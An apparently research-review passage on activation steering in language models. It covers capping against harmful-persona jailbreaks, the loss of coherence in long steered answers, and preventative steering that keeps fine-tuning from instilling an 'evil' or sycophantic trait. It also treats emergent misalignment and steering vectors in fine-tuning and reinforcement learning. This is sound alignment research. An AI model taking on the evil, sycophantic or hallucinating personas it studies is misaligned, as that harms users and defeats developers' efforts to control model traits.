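Here τ is the cap, and h·v measures how far the activation h extends along the assistant direction v, which has length one. If τ is 10 and h·v is 7, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises h·v to 10. If h·v is 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The cap is a floor here because the aim is to keep the model close to a good persona, but it would be a ceiling for an unwanted trait such as sycophancy.

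The researchers tested capping on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B with jailbreaks that ask the model to play a harmful character. It reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the result is probably slightly too favorable. But the knowledge and mathematics tests had 1,400 and 1,000 questions, enough to reveal a large loss.

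Capping worked only when applied to several layers at once, eight in Qwen and 16 in Llama, and still did no visible harm. The number of layers alone therefore probably doesn't explain the damage in the fact-learning experiment. Unlike repeated subtraction, capping adds nothing at a layer if earlier layers have already corrected the shortfall.

These experiments show that general abilities can survive inference-time steering. None of them used a model that had just learned new facts, so they don't show how many of the 1,000 facts the model could still have recalled under capped or head-only steering.

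### What multiple-choice tests miss

Many of the reassuring results come from multiple-choice tests, which give steering little chance to do damage. In both *Steering at the Source* and Raj's experiments, steering begins when the model starts its answer. If the answer is a single letter, the model reads the whole question unsteered and then has to get about one token right. A written answer requires hundreds of steered tokens, and the model bases each one on those before it. Suppose steering gives each token a 0.5% chance of sending the answer off course. A one-token answer would stay on course 99.5% of the time, but a 300-token answer would do so only 22% of the time.

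*Steering at the Source* found that MMLU accuracy barely moved at steering strengths where the written answers had already become incoherent. Perplexity didn't reliably track this loss of coherence either, and scores on an instruction-following test declined only after it had happened.

Errors don't have to build up like this. *VERS* (2026) steered a reasoning model away from expressing doubt by adding a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks in each answer. The effect was as strong at the fiftieth paragraph as at the start, and tests showed no sign of damage. This method leaves most tokens alone, which may be why it holds up over long answers.

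Raj tested the mismatch by applying the settings chosen under the 3-point limit to tasks that weren't multiple choice. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the models solve in writing, accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average. The estimate is rough, because each case used only 64 questions and the loss was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. Still, the average loss is more than three times what the limit allowed on any multiple-choice test.

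Raj also had the models answer open questions, 24 for each of three behaviors, with steering in both directions and without it. In 12 of the 288 comparisons, at least one answer failed to finish within 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven of them when it was steered against refusal. Two-option questions can't reveal this fault because the test ends once the model chooses.

Steering can also change written answers in subtler ways. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) compares steered and unsteered answers on qualities such as depth of reasoning, use of evidence and self-contradiction. In one example, the unsteered model chose a vacation now over a longer one next year and explained the trade-off. The steered model chose to wait but barely explained why. A test that recorded only the choice would show that the steering had worked but would not detect the loss of explanation.

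Multiple-choice tests can also exaggerate how well steering works. In Raj's experiment, a second model rated open answers from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed each behavior. Sycophancy fell from 2.29 to 1.35 when Raj steered against it and rose to 2.77 when Raj steered toward it. But hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 with steering in either direction, so the models made up slightly more even when the vector was supposed to make them more truthful. The difference is small, and Raj didn't check the ratings against human ones. Runjin Chen and Arditi lowered hallucination in open answers by subtracting a vector at every layer, but they accepted a large loss of accuracy. Raj chose the layer and strength using two-option questions and a 3-point limit, which may have made the steering too weak to suppress hallucination in open answers.

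## How adding a vector changes what fine-tuning learns

Preventative steering pushes a model toward a trait throughout training, yet the finished model shows less of the trait than it would have without the steering. A toy model with two numbers shows how this can happen. Measurements on a real model match the toy model in several ways, but not all.

### A toy model

Suppose a language model predicts its training examples best when its activation along the trait direction is 4. Two things contribute to that activation: w, which the weights produce, and s, which the added vector supplies. Before fine-tuning, w is 0. The loss is

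L = ½(w + s − 4)²

The optimizer can change w but not s. The slope of the loss with respect to w is w + s − 4, and the optimizer moves w against the slope until the slope reaches zero at w = 4 − s.

| Added vector, s | Loss before training | First push on w | w after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | +4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | −2 | −2 |

When training ends, the developer removes s, so the finished model's activation along the trait direction is just w.

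With no vector, the weights have to produce the full 4 that the examples require, and the finished model has the trait. With s = 4, the vector already supplies that amount, so the slope of the loss is zero from the start, the optimizer doesn't change w, and removing the vector returns the model to 0. *Persona vectors* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the original research, similarly explains that preventative steering relieves the model of the pressure to change its personality, and loosely compares it to a vaccine.

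With s = 6, the vector overshoots by 2, so the optimizer lowers w to −2 to cancel the excess. The total during training is still 4, so the model fits the examples as well as before. When the vector is removed, w stays at −2, and the finished model leans further from the trait than the original did. The vector has therefore reversed the pressure to learn the trait, whereas s = 4 only relieved it and left the weights unchanged along this direction.

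If s is negative, the finished model has more of the trait than if nobody had steered it. For example, if a developer subtracts 2 during training, the optimizer raises w to 6 to compensate. Something like this may have happened in an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt, described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised its rate of broad misalignment from 24% to 51%, while a random vector of the same size lowered it. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the rise to the optimizer compensating for the subtraction. They trained each version only once, so the exact figures may not replicate.

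The toy model assumes that fine-tuning can teach the weights to produce a shift along one particular direction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) provides direct evidence that it can. Models trained on text from a steered model developed activation shifts that lined up with the steering vector, usually within the first 1,000 training steps, even when the vector was random. However, that text came from a model with a single vector added, so there was little to learn besides the shift, whereas examples of evil answers could teach a model many other things.

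### Measuring the push on a real model

Grant and colleagues looked for relief and reversal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the "evil" trait. Fine-tuning the model for three passes through their most extreme evil examples raised its trait score from 0 to 91.7. When they added the evil vector at layer 20 with a coefficient of 2, the score reached only 33.3.

They examined the *gradient* of the loss at layer 20 to see how the vector affected training. For each token, the gradient is a list with one entry for each number in the activation. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Reversing all the signs gives the direction in which a small change to the activation would reduce the loss fastest.

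Grant and colleagues then compared this loss-reducing direction with the trait vector v, using the cosine between them:

C = cosine(−gradient, v)

A cosine is 1 when two directions match, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Training therefore pushes the activation toward evil when C is positive, like the +4 in the toy model, and away from evil when C is negative, like the −2.

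Averaged over the tokens of 200 evil training examples, C, the push along the trait direction, was 0.0122 without steering and −0.0214 with the evil vector added. The push therefore changed sign before the model had learned anything, as in the toy model.

Both cosines are tiny. An activation in this model has 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of around 0.017, positive or negative. A value of 0.0122 at a single token could therefore easily arise by chance, but an average of 0.0122 over thousands of tokens is unlikely to, because accidental agreements and disagreements mostly cancel out. Grant and colleagues checked this with a random direction and found an average close to zero.

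Adding a random vector of the same length as the evil one created a push against the random vector, stronger than the push that the evil vector created against itself. Adding the random vector did not reverse the push toward evil, and after training, the model kept 98% of the evil score of the model trained without steering. The toy model accounts for both findings. The best value along a random direction is about 0, so adding 6 leads the optimizer toward −6 in that direction and does not affect the trait.

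This control also weakens the rival explanation that the vector is only a cue. A model might learn to be evil when it detects an unusual shift in its activations and to behave normally otherwise. If the vector were only a cue, a random vector should work as well as an evil one.

The gradient is an indirect measure because training changes activations only through the weights. Every token shares those weights, so a change that suits one token also alters the activations at others. Grant and colleagues therefore took one training step on each of 100 evil examples, with and without steering, and measured the activations before and after each step with the vector removed. At layer 20, for all 100 examples, the steered step moved the activations less toward evil, or further away from it, than the unsteered step did.

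The same pattern appeared after full training. Without steering, the model's activations on evil text ended up 5.7 units further toward evil than the original model's, while with steering they ended up 7.0 units further away from evil than the original's after the vector was removed. If steering had only relieved the pressure to shift toward evil during training, the activations would have ended up about where they began.

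The push also weakened during training, as it does in the toy model when w approaches its final value. With the vector present, the cosine shrank in magnitude from −0.0226 to −0.0040. (The starting value differs slightly from the earlier one because Grant and colleagues used 100 examples here instead of 200.) The trait score followed a similar course, rising early and then leveling off.

When Grant and colleagues measured the same steered weights without the vector, the push toward evil had grown from 0.0122 to 0.0308. The push also grows in the toy model, from +4 before training to +6 at w = −2 with s removed. This suggests that a protected model could quickly learn the trait if someone later fine-tuned it on similar data without steering, so the protection probably doesn't last beyond the steered training run.

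### Why the loss is lowest where the push changes sign

In the toy model, the loss before training falls as s rises from 0 to 4, then rises again. The push on w changes sign at s = 4, where that loss is lowest. Grant and colleagues show that a similar link between the direction of the push and the size of the loss must hold in a real model.

They call the coefficient ε, so the steered activation is h + εv. Consider a single token where v is (3, 1), as in the earlier arithmetic example, and the gradient is (−2, 1). Raising ε by 0.01 adds 0.03 to the activation's first number and 0.01 to its second. The loss changes by about

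(−2 × 0.03) + (1 × 0.01) = −0.05

The loss therefore falls at a rate of 5 per unit of ε. That rate is what we get by multiplying the gradient by v, entry by entry, and adding the products: (−2 × 3) + (1 × 1) = −5. Since steering adds the vector at every token, the total effect is the sum over tokens:

dL/dε = Σ (gradient at token t) · v

If the sum is negative, adding slightly more of the vector v would reduce the loss. The optimizer can also reduce the loss by changing the weights to produce more of v, which pushes the model toward the trait. If the sum is positive, too much of the vector has been added, and training pushes the model away from the trait. The push changes direction where the sum is zero, which is also where the loss is lowest.

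Grant and colleagues measured the loss at a range of coefficients before any fine-tuning. The loss was lowest at 0.75, and the average cosine changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. The match isn't perfect because the cosine ignores the size of each gradient, so a token that barely affects the loss counts as much as one that dominates it. In a wider check on 44 combinations of vector, data and prompt, the sum itself changed sign within 0.06 of the coefficient with the lowest loss, while the cosine did so within 0.41 and usually much closer.

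Grant and colleagues used a coefficient of 2 for most of their training, well past the point where the loss was lowest. Steering at that coefficient raised the average loss per token from 3.703 to 3.968, equivalent to lowering the probability the model typically gave the correct next token from about 2.5% to 1.9%.

The loss on evil text fits poorly with a simple version of Anthropic's explanation, which researchers often call *explaining away*. If the vector accounts for the evil in the examples, this loss should fall when the vector is present. It fell slightly at coefficients up to 1, but stronger steering raised it and also better protected the model from becoming evil. After training, the evil score was 63.3 with a coefficient of 1, 33.3 with 2 and 2.8 with 9.

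The results with a random vector fit this view even less well. At a coefficient of 2, the random vector raised the loss to 3.938, almost as much as the evil vector did, but it prevented almost none of the trait, while the evil vector prevented most of it. The average loss alone therefore can't explain the protection.

In the toy model, a vector can raise the loss and still protect. With s = 10, the starting loss is ½(10 − 4)² = 18, compared with 8 without a vector, and training takes w to −6. Any s above 8 makes the examples harder to predict than they are without a vector, but training still pushes w below zero. This happens because the direction of fine-tuning depends on which changes would reduce the loss, not on how high the loss is.

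Explaining away could still hold for the distinctly evil words in an answer. Grant and colleagues averaged the loss over every token, and many tokens in an evil answer are ordinary words such as "the". The vector may make the evil words easier to predict and everything else harder. Measuring the loss on the evil words alone would test this, but they leave that to future work. They also found that prompts asking for evil answers lowered the average loss to 3.358. Explaining away may therefore describe *inoculation prompting*, which uses such prompts during training instead of a vector, better than it describes steering.

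### Changing the push directly

A change in the gradient could accompany the protection without causing it. Grant and colleagues tested this by editing the gradient during training. After the model processes an example, the training program works backward through the layers, computing the gradient at each one, and uses it to update the weights. At every layer and every token, they either forced the part of the gradient along the evil vector to push away from evil, forced it to push toward evil, or removed it. They left the rest of the gradient unchanged.

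The table gives the evil scores after one pass through the data. "Ordinary data" consists of harmless answers.

| Data and steering | Direction edited | No edit | Forced away | Forced toward | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil data, no steering | Evil | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Evil data, no steering | Random | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 90.2 |
| Evil data, preventative steering | Evil | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
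| Evil data, preventative steering | Random | 23.6 | 31.0 | 27.8 | 20.8 |
| Ordinary data, no steering | Evil | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 0.0 |

The direction in which the gradient pushes a model can determine whether it learns to be evil. Editing the gradient to push away from evil stopped an unsteered model from learning the trait, even though it trained only on evil answers. Editing it to push toward evil produced an evil model from harmless data. The same edits along a random direction had almost no effect on an unsteered model, so the results don't come from editing the gradient in general.

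It is less clear how much of preventative steering's protection works this way. Removing the push along the evil vector raised the steered model's score from 23.6 to 43.2. Edits along a random direction moved the score by up to about 7 points, so a rise of nearly 20 is probably real. But the score stayed far below 90, which means much of the protection survived without the push.

These edits are also much cruder than steering. Forcing the push toward evil cut the unsteered model's coherence from 89.4 to 31.0, so some of those high evil scores come from a badly damaged model. Forcing the push away from evil did less damage over one pass, with coherence at 81.8, but over three passes it made the model unusable.

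In the toy model, ordinary steering is stable because the push shrinks as w approaches its final value and disappears when w reaches it. Grant and colleagues observed the same pattern in the real model, whose activations moved about 7 units away from evil and then stayed there. The forced push caused the collapse because it never shrank. It kept driving the activations in one direction until they had moved more than 800 units, and the model wrote nonsense.

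### Removing a trait the model already has

The toy model's final w doesn't depend on where w starts. If earlier training has brought w to 4, ordinary training on the same data changes nothing, because the slope is zero. If a developer then adds s = 6, the total becomes 10, and the optimizer lowers w from 4 to −2. More training on bad examples should therefore remove a bad trait, as long as the vector is present.

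Grant and colleagues found that steering during fine-tuning can also reduce a trait the model has already learned. They took a model that earlier fine-tuning had given an evil score of 91.7 and trained it again on the same evil examples. Without steering, the score barely changed, at 91.4. With a steering coefficient of 2, it fell to about 30, close to the 33.3 that a fresh model, one without the earlier fine-tuning, reached with the same steering. With a coefficient of 9, it fell to about 3. At every strength they compared, the reduction was within 3 points of what the same coefficient prevented in a fresh model, so the earlier fine-tuning had very little effect on the final score.

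A model with a milder form of the trait was easier to correct. Its score fell from 34.3 to 2.1 after training with a steering coefficient of 2, but only to 30.3 after the same training without steering. Before this second round of training, the average cosine was −0.0039 without the vector and −0.0414 with it. Adding the vector to a toy model that already has the trait also strengthens the push away from it, from −2 to −6, because the vector and the weights both contribute to the trait.

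Relief alone, in the sense of leaving the weights untouched, can't explain these results, because a model that already has the trait can lose it only if its weights change. A fairly weak vector can cause that change. In the toy model, s = 4 would bring w from 4 back to 0. So an intensity that only prevents a fresh model from learning the trait can remove it from a model that already has it.

The same reasoning may explain the earlier experiments with harmless medical data, in which preventative steering reduced sycophancy and hallucination to about zero although the data taught neither. If the best value along the trait direction is 0, any positive s leads the optimizer to a negative w. So when a developer steers only as a precaution and the data turns out to be clean, the vector will probably still reduce any of the trait the model already had.

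### Why the account is incomplete

Grant and colleagues say that the reversed push is one cause of the protection but that a complete explanation is still missing. Their strongest evidence that the explanation is incomplete is the unsteered model that scored 89.6 after they removed the push along the evil vector. In the toy model, removing that push would leave w at 0 and prevent the trait completely, but the real model became just as evil without it. It must have learned the trait partly through other directions, or through changes elsewhere that indirectly shifted its activations along the evil vector.

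The strength of steering needed for protection is further evidence that a single number along a single direction doesn't determine how evil the model's answers are. If the toy model were accurate, the coefficient with the lowest loss, 0.75, would be enough to keep the trait from developing at all. But the real model still scored 63.3 with a coefficient of 1. With a coefficient of 2, it scored 33.3, even though its activations on evil text were further from evil than the original model's, which would suggest a score of 0.

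The change in the gradient also extends beyond the vector's own direction. Adding the evil vector changed the gradient in a fairly uniform way across examples, with 65% of the change, measured by squared size, along one main direction. But that direction had a cosine of only 0.254 with the evil vector, and Grant and colleagues calculated that less than 8% of the whole change lay along the vector itself. The rest may contribute to the protection, interfere with learning, or do nothing important.

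The way later layers respond to the vector may be part of the missing explanation. The toy model assumes that they always respond fully. But if training could reduce their response by a third, a vector of 6 would have the effect of a vector of 4, and the loss would reach zero with no change in w. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) hints that this happens. A refusal vector added while training a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers had less effect on the model after training, and computing a new vector from the trained model restored only part of the effect. The more a model learns to disregard the vector, the less the vector substitutes for the trait, and the weights may then learn some of the trait themselves.

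Grant and colleagues trained and tested their models with the same system prompt, a short instruction that comes before the conversation. When they tested the steered model with a different system prompt, its evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8, while the unsteered model's score fell by only about 7 points. Most of the evil behavior the model learned despite the steering had apparently become tied to the training prompt. The model therefore seems to use cues to some extent, though the random-vector test rules out a cue as the whole explanation. A developer who tests a steered model only under a new prompt could miss most of the trait it has learned.

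Across other traits and models, the size of the reversal doesn't reliably predict how well steering protects against the trait. Tiejin Chen and colleagues used vectors that pointed toward correct answers instead of a bad trait. Steered training changed the activations in a direction almost perpendicular to the vector (cosine about −0.05), which is closer to relieving the pressure to learn than to reversing it. Which of these a vector does probably depends on its strength and on what the examples teach.

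### What this means for capability

This mechanism suggests that preventative steering should do less damage than inference-time steering. In the toy model, both can reach the same trait level. A developer can train with s = 4 and finish with w = 0, or train without a vector, finish with w = 4 and subtract 4 from every activation whenever the model runs. Subtracting at inference risks misdirecting attention and pushing activations outside their normal range every time the model is used, whereas preventative steering alters activations only during training, when the optimizer can adjust the weights to compensate.

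That advantage has limits, because reversal leaves its own shift in the weights. A shift of seven units did little visible harm to Grant and colleagues' model, which scored 86.0 for coherence after training with a coefficient of 2. But when they raised the coefficient to 100, using an earlier version of the vector, the activations moved more than 800 units and coherence fell to 0. Removing the vector didn't help, because the damage was in the weights.

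Moderate steering can also weaken useful skills in a less obvious way, because the weights don't learn the part of a shift that the vector already supplies. For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, and the trait vector affects only the first. The examples teach a trait, which requires a shift of (3, 0), and a useful skill, which requires (1, 5). Together they require (4, 5). If the developer adds (4, 0) during training, the weights learn only (0, 5). When the developer removes the vector, the model doesn't have the trait, but it also lacks the part of the skill that lies in the same direction, because it has a shift of (0, 5) instead of (1, 5).

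A skill that required (0, 5) would have been unaffected. This may be why an evil vector didn't stop a model from learning correct medical advice, while a hallucination vector lowered its accuracy on new facts by 14 points. Learning to state an unfamiliar fact and learning to make one up could easily share part of a direction. The overlap can be less obvious. Grant and colleagues' evil vector also kept the model from fully learning to write in capital letters.

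Stronger steering can weaken existing skills as well as block new ones. With s = 6 in this example, the weights end at (−2, 5), and any older ability that relied on the first number is also reduced by 2. The optimizer's calculation does not distinguish a bad habit from a useful one that lies along the same direction, so a vector strong enough to remove an acquired trait could also remove an acquired skill.

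## Tests with vectors aimed at correct answers

The experiments described so far used vectors for traits that developers want to avoid. Tiejin Chen and colleagues instead used a vector that points toward the correct answers in the training data. Adding it during fine-tuning raised test scores, while adding it at inference lowered them.

The gain from training is odd. In preventative steering, the weights don't learn what the vector already supplies, so a vector that supplies correct answers during training should leave the model worse at giving them once the vector is removed. The most likely explanation is that the vector mostly supplies something other than correct answers.

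### From the model's own answers to the reference answers

A model that learns from worked solutions trains on text it wouldn't have written itself. To measure the difference, Tiejin Chen and colleagues had the model answer every training question before fine-tuning. They ran its answer and the dataset's reference answer through the model, averaged the activations over each answer at a middle layer, and subtracted:

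δ = (mean activation on the reference answer) − (mean activation on the model's own answer)

This gives one vector per question. The calculation does not depend on whether the model's own answer was right. When that answer was right, δ reflects only differences in wording, length and method, so it is imprecise to say the vector points toward "correct answers".

The researchers applied these vectors in two ways. In the first, they averaged the vectors over the dataset and added half of the average to each activation h. In the second, they rotated h toward h + δ, where δ is the question's own vector, keeping the length of h unchanged. Suppose h is (4, 0) and the vector is (0, 4). Adding half the vector gives (4, 2), which is longer than h and points 27 degrees away from it. A full rotation toward (4, 4) would turn h by 45 degrees, but the researchers rotated only a tenth of the way, which gives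 about (3.99, 0.31).

The rotation is the smaller change, but it carries information about the particular answer the model has to predict. The rotation can't directly inflate the test scores, because Tiejin Chen and colleagues tested the trained models without any vector.

They used LoRA to fine-tune three Qwen models and one Llama model, each with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, for one pass through the data. The datasets were GSM8K, MATH, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning) and MBPP (short programming problems). They steered only the answer tokens, since only those count toward the loss.

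### The same vector with the same sign

Steering with a trait vector uses opposite signs during training and at inference. Here the target is desirable, so the vector is added in both cases. The last column of the table shows the results of adding half of the mean vector to the plainly fine-tuned model while it answers. In the two distillation rows, the model learned from answers written by Qwen3-8B, a larger model that reasons at length before answering. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

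| Model and test | Plain fine-tuning | Rotation in training | Mean vector in training | Mean vector at inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 59.14 | 64.14 | 62.85 | 44.43 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 24.60 | 27.20 | 27.00 | 19.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 76.88 | 80.21 | 80.14 | 71.87 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 80.06 | 84.61 | 81.73 | 77.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K (distillation) | 65.81 | 67.40 | 67.55 | 63.53 |
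| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH (distillation) | 21.20 | 33.60 | 31.20 | 10.80 |

To compare training with inference, the paper uses the rotation results for the first four rows. On GSM8K with the smallest model, steering in training scored 64.14% and steering at inference scored 44.43%. But these two runs differ in the vector and in how the researchers applied it, as well as in timing. Comparing the last two columns isolates the timing better. Adding the mean vector in training helped in all six cases, by 1.7 to 10 points, while adding it at inference hurt in all six, by 2.3 to 14.7 points. The smaller gains are uncertain, since the paper elsewhere gives 61.11% instead of 62.85% for the first of these runs.

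Tiejin Chen and colleagues wanted to compare two uses of one direction. They chose the vector's strength for training and don't claim that it is a good vector for inference. The model given ordinary fine-tuning had also already learned from the reference answers, so adding the vector may have pushed it past them. That can't fully explain the problem, because the vector didn't help the original model either.

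The vector did help the original model with the easier task of continuing a reference solution already in progress, though not with writing a correct solution of its own. When the researchers fed the model the reference answers one token at a time, adding the vector usually made the next token of the reference more probable. It did so for at least 73% of questions in eight of the ten combinations of model and data they tried.

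A fair trial of inference-time steering would choose the layer and strength that work best for producing correct answers. *RealControlBench* (2026) chooses them using 60 mathematics problems separate from the test. It tests a similar vector, which points from a model's own solutions toward correct ones written by GPT-5.1. Across all its tasks, which include following instructions and using software tools, the gains from steering varied by model, and no method was consistently best.

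### Offloading

Tiejin Chen and colleagues attribute the gain from training to *offloading*. They argue that the vector mainly carries the style and format of the reference answers. While the vector is present, the weights don't need to learn that style and format, so training changes the weights mostly in ways that affect whether an answer is right. This would make the method closely related to preventative steering, with the reference style as the unwanted trait.

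The main evidence is how training changed the activations. Without steering, the change at the middle layer pointed partly along the vector, so the model was learning to produce that shift on its own. With steering, the cosine between the change and the vector was about −0.05, so the two were almost perpendicular. The same happens in the toy model when the vector supplies the whole shift.

They also checked whether the LoRA matrices had learned to cancel the vector. The updates were about the same size with and without steering, and the part of the steered update along the vector was only about 0.000001. This second figure is hard to interpret because, with 1,536 numbers per activation, even a random update would typically have about 2.5% of its size along any one direction. The tiny value may come from how they scaled the measurement. The activation measurement is better evidence because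 weights in earlier layers can also shift an activation indirectly.

The distillation results also fit this account, because steering helped most when the training text was very unlike the model's own and plain fine-tuning went badly. When the smallest model learned GSM8K from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, plain fine-tuning reached 74.83% and the mean vector added nothing. With the dataset's own solutions, plain fine-tuning reached only 59.14%, and the vector helped. On MATH, plain fine-tuning reached 41.60% with answers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. It reached 21.20% with the long reasoning of Qwen3-8B, and there steering added 10 points or more. Some of the gain may therefore come from avoiding damage rather than from learning more mathematics.

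In another experiment, fading the vector out during training lowered accuracy to 58.07%, slightly below plain fine-tuning. Offloading would explain this, because the model could learn the reference style as the vector disappeared.

No one has shown directly that the vector supplies style. One way to check would be to compare the finished models' answers with the reference answers for length, layout and wording. If the vector does supply style, the steered model's answers should resemble the references less, even though it gets more answers right. Tiejin Chen and colleagues suggest a different test for future work, which is to vary the layer or strength of the steering. The settings that steer the original model most effectively should leave the least for the weights to learn along the vector.

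### Why trait steering overshoots

Offloading leaves the weights nearly unchanged along the vector. But in experiments by Grant and colleagues, preventative steering left the trained model's activations 7.0 units further from evil than the original model's.

Steering strength could explain much of the difference. Neither group rescaled its mean vectors, so a coefficient of 1 adds the whole gap between the two sets of answers. Grant and colleagues added twice the gap, while Tiejin Chen and colleagues added half of it, or rotated a tenth of the way. On evil data, the push on the weights changed sign between coefficients of 0.5 and 0.75, which puts 2 far above the change and 0.5 just below it. The losses fit this explanation, since the "evil" vector made its training data harder to predict, while the reference vector usually made its data easier to predict.

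The vectors also differ in what they contrast. Grant and colleagues compared one model's answers under opposite instructions, which isolates a trait fairly well. The reference vector comes from comparing texts by different authors, so it mixes many differences, and training may work better with more of some and less of others. Grant and colleagues also steered at a later layer and on every token, including those in the prompt.

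The two results may differ less than they appear to, because one is a distance and the other a cosine. If training changed the activations a lot in other directions, a cosine of −0.05 could still correspond to a noticeable move away from the reference style. Measuring the distance with the reference vector at several coefficients from 0.5 to 2 would show whether that vector also overshoots.

### Controls and failures

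The gain depends on the direction of the vector. On GSM8K, the smallest model scored 54.82% after training with a random vector for each question and 54.58% after training with the mean vector reversed. Both scores are below the 59.14% it reached with no vector. But these controls don't specifically support offloading as the explanation. If offloading were the cause, a reversed vector should do more harm than a random one, because the weights would have to learn extra reference style to make up for the subtraction, but the two scores were about the same.

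Repeat runs support the improvement in mathematics. The researchers trained with three random seeds, using the rotation method:

| Model and test | Plain fine-tuning | Rotation in training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 58.81 | 62.75 | 3.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 77.66 | 80.74 | 3.08 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 25.80 | 27.00 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 42.47 | 47.07 | 4.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 42.47 | 46.20 | 3.73 |
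| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH (distillation) | 18.13 | 33.47 | 15.34 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MBPP | 46.13 | 46.47 | 0.34 |

Every mathematics result improved on all three seeds. The gain on MBPP was smaller than the variation between runs.

Steering failed most clearly on code. Tiejin Chen and colleagues compared the reference vector with a second direction, from programs that failed their tests to programs that passed. The cosine was −0.447, so the reference vector pointed partly away from working code. They conclude that steering with it pushed the model in the wrong direction. But the push ends with training, so if offloading were the main effect, the weights would not have learned the harmful part of the shift, and the model should have improved.

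They then trained the 7-billion-parameter model with the direction toward passing programs, and its score rose from 64.8% to 66.0%. If the offloading account were right, the score should have fallen, because the vector would have supplied what the weights needed to learn. The rise is only 6 problems out of 500, so it is weak evidence against the account, but the code results don't support it.

On Llama-3.2-3B, the default settings gave almost no benefit. The rotation raised accuracy by an average of 0.23 points across the four datasets, but lowered GSM8K accuracy from 62.09% to 61.79%. Moving the rotation from layer 15 to layer 10 or 19 raised the GSM8K score to 63.31%. The paper recommends choosing the layer through short trial runs on held-out training data, which led to layer 10 in this case.

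Steering at every layer was worse. With the usual coefficient of 0.5, training collapsed, and about 92% of the smallest model's GSM8K answers came out empty or cut short. Runjin Chen and Arditi steered at every layer without a collapse, so the total steering strength probably matters more than the number of layers.

Even in distillation, the two ways of steering sometimes had opposite effects. When Qwen3-4B learned GSM8K from a Gemma model that reasons at length, the rotation raised accuracy from 62.70% to 67.63%, but the mean vector lowered it to 52.77%. A developer would therefore need to test the vector on each new combination of model and data.

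### Steering practice answers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem instead of imitating a reference text. An automatic checker marks the answers, and the optimizer makes the correct ones more likely. If all the answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

In *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR*, Zeng, Jing and colleagues (2026) used steering to make the practice answers more varied. They collected activation differences between right and wrong answers to the same problem, sorted them into three clusters, and made a vector from each cluster. They updated these vectors throughout training. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, two without steering and two with each vector.

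The vectors steered the model only while it wrote its answers. The optimizer then updated the weights of the unsteered model, so the weights had to learn to produce the successful steered answers without the vectors' help. This resembles the experiments in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, where training on a steered model's text moved a second model toward the vector. The effect was weaker but still present when training changed all of the weights instead of only LoRA matrices.

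Zeng and colleagues compared steering during training with steering at inference in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The scores are average accuracies on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | No steering at inference | Steering at inference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.74 | 18.86 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 25.47 | 25.81 |
| Reinforcement learning with steered practice answers | 30.34 | 30.85 |

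Steering the practice answers during training gained 4.87 points over ordinary reinforcement learning, while steering the ordinary model at inference gained 0.34. The vectors were clearly more useful in training, but steering at inference did no harm here. Its effect may have been small because the steering was fairly weak, with vectors of length one and a coefficient of 0.5.

About half of the gain didn't depend on the vectors pointing in the right direction. The score was 27.76 with random vectors in place of the learned ones and 27.87 with reversed vectors. Both kinds of vector did harm in Tiejin Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning. The difference makes sense, because steering the model badly during practice just produces a wrong answer, which the checker marks down, and steering it in an unusual direction sometimes leads to a solution it wouldn't otherwise have tried.

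The benefit was smaller in a larger model with 8 billion parameters, whose score rose from 48.96 to 50.83. The benefit was also smaller with a better training algorithm, under which the small model scored 27.73 without steering and 29.07 with steered practice answers.

Tiejin Chen and colleagues also used a vector in reinforcement learning, to rank wrong answers rather than to steer the model. Wrong answers ranked higher the more closely their activations resembled those of right answers, so that the model could learn something even from a problem it always failed. On GSM8K, average accuracy over three seeds rose from 77.60% to 78.13%, a difference that could easily be chance.

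### Vectors trained for use at inference

Inference-time steering can improve reasoning considerably when the vector is trained rather than computed by averaging activations. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a set of steering vectors while keeping the model's weights fixed. On standard mathematics tests, the steered models matched models trained with full reinforcement learning.

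In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found that a single such vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B recovered more than half of the gain from full training. Its main effect was to make the model begin its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain.

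A vector trained on one model can reduce accuracy in another, even a close relative. When Sinii and colleagues moved a set of vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy fell below the unsteered level. Vectors trained on the general base version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave it about half the benefit of vectors trained on the Instruct model itself.

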